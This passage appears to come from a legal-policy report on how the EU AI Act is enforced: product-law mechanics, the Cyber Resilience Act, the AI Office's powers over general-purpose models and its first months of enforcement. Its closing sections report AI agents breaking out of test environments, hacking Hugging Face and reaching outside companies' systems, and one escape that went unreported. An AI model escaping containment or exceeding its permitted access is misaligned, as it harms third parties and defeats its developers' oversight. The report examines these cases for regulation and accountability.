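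Product safety law and equality law also differ in principle. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit asked in the title of a 2023 paper whether the AI Act was "a medley of product safety and fundamental rights". Product safety law allows some remaining risk if it is small enough. In an equality claim, the question is whether an employer treated a particular woman worse because of her sex, and a low error rate across all applicants is no defence. Grading can help an authority decide which system to deal with first, but not whether somebody's rights were infringed.

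### Product inspectors and fundamental rights

An official who can test toys or radio equipment may not know when a difference in treatment is unlawful. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that each country would need the equivalent of only 1 to 25 full-time staff, depending on what it already had.

The final AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product risks. It also assigns supervision of AI in sensitive areas such as policing and migration to data protection authorities or comparable bodies, and normally leaves AI in products such as lifts to the inspectors who already cover those products.

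The AI Act names no specialist regulator for hiring and education. Lithuania's communications regulator can compel the firm to hand over its data, but it would need an equality body to explain what the data mean in law. Article 77 gives equality bodies a role in enforcement, but they cannot ban a system under the AI Act, and they now depend on a busy regulator to pass on their requests for documents on hiring tools.

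Expertise also matters before inspections, when technical standards are written. These standards will influence how providers test for bias, and industry has a large role in writing them. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants to replace the current system with a permanent, independent body of experts within the Commission, according to Ashton. These experts could assess standards against fundamental rights. Industry groups broadly want to keep the current system.

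### Ordinary software under the Cyber Resilience Act

Like the AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies the goods system to software. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include operating systems and apps sold without hardware. A program's CE marking can appear on a website or on its declaration of conformity. Market surveillance authorities check programs using their powers under the Market Surveillance Regulation.

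The law deals with change by requiring the manufacturer to handle security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A security update that does not change the product's purpose is generally not a substantial modification. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They must send a first warning within 24 hours. This reporting duty covers software already on the market, whereas many older AI systems will not be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties. Most of the law's other requirements start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for hiring tools.

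This is good evidence that goods law can work for software that changes, but weaker evidence that it can work for cloud services. The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing only if the manufacturer is responsible for it and a product cannot perform one of its functions without it. A hiring tool that employers open in a browser would probably fall outside that Act, although the provider's servers would be covered if the provider supplied an app that relies on them. The AI Act covers the tool with or without an app, so it extends goods law further than the Cyber Resilience Act does.

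The two laws also deal with different kinds of harm. A security flaw is usually the same in every copy of a program, and a specialist can demonstrate it without deciding what is fair. The Cyber Resilience Act is therefore a better answer to the objection about change than to those about discrimination and expertise.

### The planned European Product Act

The Commission intends to revise the Market Surveillance Regulation as part of the European Product Act, a package that also covers the New Legislative Framework and the rules on standards. Ashton describes the review of market surveillance as an immediate response to political concerns, mainly about online imports. The Commission scheduled its evaluation of the existing regulation for the last quarter of 2026, after the planned date of the proposal to replace it.

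*Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026) reports that a draft seen by journalists in September 2026 would make a business established in the EU legally responsible for imported products that break the rules. Online marketplaces would have to check that a product has a digital passport (an electronic record of its identity and compliance) or another record naming the manufacturer. They would also have to remove illegal products and keep them from reappearing. A marketplace that failed to do so could, in some circumstances, become liable for the product itself.

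The draft EU Product Act would charge importers a fee towards the cost of market surveillance, with a lower rate for bulk goods than for single parcels. It would also give customs new digital tools to find non-compliant imports (Kroet, 2026, *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*) and centralise enforcement (Euronews, 2026, *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products*).

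These provisions are mainly about parcels. An import fee and better customs tools would do nothing about a hiring tool on a foreign server. The draft may also contain less-noticed rules on software, which some governments had asked for. In their May paper, Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden wanted the new framework to allow for changes to products after they go on the market, including products with a software component. They also wanted clear rules on which parts of a modified product need a new assessment. A Council of the EU document contains the same request.

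A stronger EU-level authority could matter more for AI than any of the measures on parcels. France and the industry groups Orgalim and BusinessEurope support an EU market surveillance authority, though the industry groups don't want it to take over all the work of national authorities. The four governments see a possible role for it in data exchange and online imports, but want the Commission to justify its mandate and funding first. Orgalim has also proposed widening the legal definition of a "product presenting a risk" to include economic harm from non-compliance. This change would mostly help honest manufacturers against cheaper competitors, but the proposal shows that the definition of risk is open to negotiation.

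The new law could change how the AI Act is enforced even if it doesn't mention AI. The AI Act takes many of its inspection powers from the Market Surveillance Regulation, so changes to those powers would normally also apply to AI systems unless the legislators decided otherwise.

The Commission planned to publish the proposal on 6 October 2026. The day before, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, described the reform as upcoming and called for an EU product compliance agency. It is unclear whether the Commission published the proposal as planned. Even if it did, the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on the text, and the 2019 regulation applies until a new law replaces it.

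## General-purpose models and the shift to the AI Office, 2023 to 2026

The Market Surveillance Regulation gives national authorities no direct power over general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends the word "product" to AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. In the hypothetical Lithuanian case, the authority can ban the hiring tool but not the language model inside it.

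The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. They agreed on rules for these models in December 2023.

### Why models strain product law

A conformity assessment tests a product against its intended purpose, which the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A hiring tool has a clear purpose, so an inspector knows to test it with job applications. The language model inside it could also write software or summarise a patient's notes, and its maker may not know how customers will use it. Nobody can test every use in advance, and good results on one use are weak evidence about another.

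A fault in a model can also spread to every system built on it. Suppose 200 firms sell hiring tools based on one model that scores women lower. National authorities could open a case against each firm and order it to correct its tool, but the model's maker could still supply the same model to other firms.

### The separate regime of 2024

The AI Act therefore puts duties on the model's provider. As the European Commission explains, the provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", usually the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25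 computing operations.

Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce these duties, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. The Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending an alert. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

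A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million.

The Commission set out how evaluations work in a regulation of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces. Evaluators can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can have at least as much access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to treat them differently from ordinary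 users.

### When the hiring tool's bias comes from the model

Suppose the Lithuanian authority has the firm run the same 1,000 pairs of applications through the language model without the firm's own tuning. The man comes out ahead in 630 pairs, compared with 640 for the tool. A gap of ten pairs could easily be chance, so most of the bias probably comes from the model.

As the provider of the high-risk system, the firm must still correct the tool. It could adjust the rankings or switch to another model, but retraining on more balanced hiring data may not be enough.

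To find the cause, the authority needs information from the model's maker, whose documentation should describe any methods it used to detect bias in the training data. If all appropriate efforts to get this information fail, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3), and the AI Office can force the maker to provide it. The Digital Omnibus left this procedure in place.

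The maker may not have broken any rule. The basic duties for models concern documentation, copyright and transparency, and none requires a model to rank men and women equally. If the model has systemic risk, the Commission could ask whether its maker assessed and reduced the danger of large-scale discrimination. Otherwise, the Commission may find only that some documentation is missing.

The firm can also complain to the European Commission if it thinks the maker has breached its duties, for instance by leaving a known limitation out of the documentation. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened for this purpose just before enforcement began. A small firm may hesitate to use it against a supplier it depends on.

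### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems whose provider had also made the underlying model, but did not expressly exclude national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the AI Office exclusively competent for these systems and extended the rule to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. The AI Office is also exclusively competent for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, which the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act.

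| Case | Who supervises the AI system |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that made its model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool built on an unrelated company's model | National authority |
| The same hiring tool after the model's maker buys the firm | AI Office |
| An AI feature in a very large online platform | AI Office |
| AI in a toy or lift, even if one company made both model and system | National authority |
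| A bank's credit scoring, even if the bank made the model | National financial supervisor |

National authorities also remain responsible for supervising AI used in critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems that police or border authorities provide, even where the system's provider also made the underlying model.

The division depends on who owns the companies, so a takeover can move a case from regulators in Vilnius to the AI Office in Brussels even if the software stays the same. It also splits some cases, because the AI Office would supervise the model maker's hiring tool while national authorities would still supervise the employers who use it, unless those employers belong to the model maker's group.

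A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In that time, a national authority handling its own case could have heard the company, ordered a correction and banned the system.

Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office the inspection powers that national authorities have under goods law, along with some new ones. Its officials can search business premises, seal rooms and question staff. It can order a company to explain its system and to keep data and documents that the AI Office may need, which could include records of an earlier version of a hiring tool that the provider might otherwise delete. The AI Office can also make a company's promises legally binding. If a company obstructs it, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or up to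 €500,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion.

Providers of high-risk AI systems that the AI Office supervises will report serious incidents to it rather than to a national authority. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. But the Digital Omnibus applies only paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 to these reports, and the duty to notify incidents under the Safety Gate provision is in paragraph 11, so these incidents have no express route into Safety Gate. If neither the provider nor its representative is based in Sweden, the Swedish authority might not hear of a fault in a tool that Swedish employers use unless the AI Office chose to tell it.

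The Commission's draft procedural rules for cases about AI systems cover matters such as a company's access to the case file and the five-year limitation period. Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly supported these provisions in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November. They wanted better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and equal treatment of the parties on time limits.

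### A poor fit or too many enforcers?

For AI systems, the Digital Omnibus mostly changed who holds the enforcement powers. Article 75a gives the AI Office the same powers from the Market Surveillance Regulation that national inspectors use. In the recitals, the legislators justify the change by citing coherence, effectiveness and the reach of these systems, and complain that countries were slow to set up their authorities. This suggests that enforcement moved to Brussels because organising it through 27 countries was inefficient, rather than because enforcement designed for goods did not fit AI.

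Binding commitments and daily penalties are additions familiar from EU competition law and the Digital Services Act. They suit a long dispute with a large company better than a case about a faulty adapter, but they only supplement the goods powers. Legislators also had aims other than efficiency. They made exceptions for toys, banks and critical infrastructure, leaving these with national authorities because specialists there already supervise them.

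For models, the first reading is more convincing. In 2024, before national authorities had enforced anything under the AI Act, legislators set separate duties for models and assigned a single enforcer. They borrowed the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from goods law but did not classify models as "products".

### The first four months

The Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, but it had few people to do so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. In June, Agence Europe had reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no figure and leaves the decision to the EU's budget procedure.

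Companies had volunteered little information beforehand. In March an official said larger providers were hesitant to share it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The evaluation unit has roughly the same number of staff.

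Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. They covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By late November the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that got out of their test environments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the Office asked about every such case, any effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. None of these requests is a finding that a company broke the law.

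Critics wanted the AI Office to move faster. In August, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, had complained that the EU learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. A month later, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quoted Benifei calling for more political backing, money and technical expertise for the AI Office. It also quoted Uuk, who argued that information requests alone cannot enforce the law.

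The scientific panel raised a related problem in October, when it warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. More staff would help the AI Office evaluate models, but it also has to learn when incidents occur.

Asking questions first is reasonable, since a weak case against a large company could fail in court. Four months is also a short time to evaluate a model and hear its provider, which gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The complaint about resources is harder to answer, because the same office must now also supervise many AI systems, and most of the duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun.

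### Weights that people have already downloaded

On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A provider could recall a hosted model as easily as other hosted software, but a recall would be harder where the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download and run.

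The law is also less clear here than the spokesman's statement suggests. Article 93 allows the Commission to request a model's recall, but the AI Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, as Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended text shows. A developer could remove the weights from its own website, stop licensing them and warn known users, but it usually could not disable copies on other people's computers. The Commission cannot sensibly fine a developer for failing to disable copies beyond its control, but it could fine the developer for releasing the model without the risk assessment that Article 55 requires.

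Responsibility for the remaining copies falls largely to national authorities. A firm that builds a hiring tool on downloaded weights is the tool's provider, and an authority can ban the tool and order employers to stop using it. If 200 firms have built such tools, the authorities again have 200 separate cases to handle. They have no such power over people who run the model privately.

The Digital Omnibus acknowledges the problem only in its recital on the ban on AI-generated intimate images, which says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how a provider released its system, and mentions open-source releases. The recital does not explain what a reasonable measure would be once thousands of people have a copy. For openly released models, the useful time to intervene is before publication. In urgent cases the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market, but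 only after making a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act.

### A model that escapes before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in affected customers in the EU. Anthropic and Google also reported that their models had got into outside companies' systems during tests.

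Goods law is of little use in such a case. If a prototype adapter starts a fire in the manufacturer's laboratory, a market surveillance authority has no product on the market to recall. Article 2(8) of the AI Act similarly excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

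The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, an official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the law during testing, though it could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the AI Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing.

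Scannell's argument fits the wording better for a model that its developer has never released. Placing a model on the market requires supplying it, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. Harm to a business in the EU is a good reason to have a rule, but it does not make the escape a supply. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market does not fill this gap, because it depends on a breach of the AI Act.

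If the model is already on sale in the EU, the exclusion for testing does not protect its provider, and the duties on security and incident reporting apply even if the incident began in a test. They also apply if the developer releases the model later. The Commission could then ask whether the risk assessment dealt with the escape and what the company did to prevent another. Soares reports that the Commission has already acknowledged one failure to report an incident, in which OpenAI's models left their test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

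Even where the AI Act applies, taking a model off the market may not prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and is using another. He suggested that regulators spell out the precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its provider has fixed the problem.

Victims may have claims under other laws, but those laws also need interpretation. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asked whether an AI company should escape liability just by saying it did not want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.
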